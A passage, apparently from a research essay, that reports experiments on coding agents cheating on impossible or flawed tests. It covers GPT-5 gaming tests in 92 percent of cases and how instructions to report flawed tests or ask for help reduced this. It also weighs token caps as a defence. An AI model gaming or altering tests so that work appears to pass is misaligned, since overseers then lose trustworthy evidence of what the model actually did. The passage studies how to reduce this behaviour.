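Changing the instructions has already reduced cheating with little loss of performance on legitimate tasks, which a cap on reasoning tokens would also need to do. On one set of impossible programming tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent by telling it to stop and report flawed tests, rather than only telling it to pass the tests without modifying them. The wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original tasks. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, with a small loss of performance on the original tasks. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

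Instructions work best when the developer knows what to forbid, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers usually won't know every possible exploit in advance. Developers can set a token cap without listing exploits, which would be an advantage if the cap reduced cheating. The exploits worth testing are therefore those the instructions don't mention, including some that take fewer tokens than the honest solution and some that take more.
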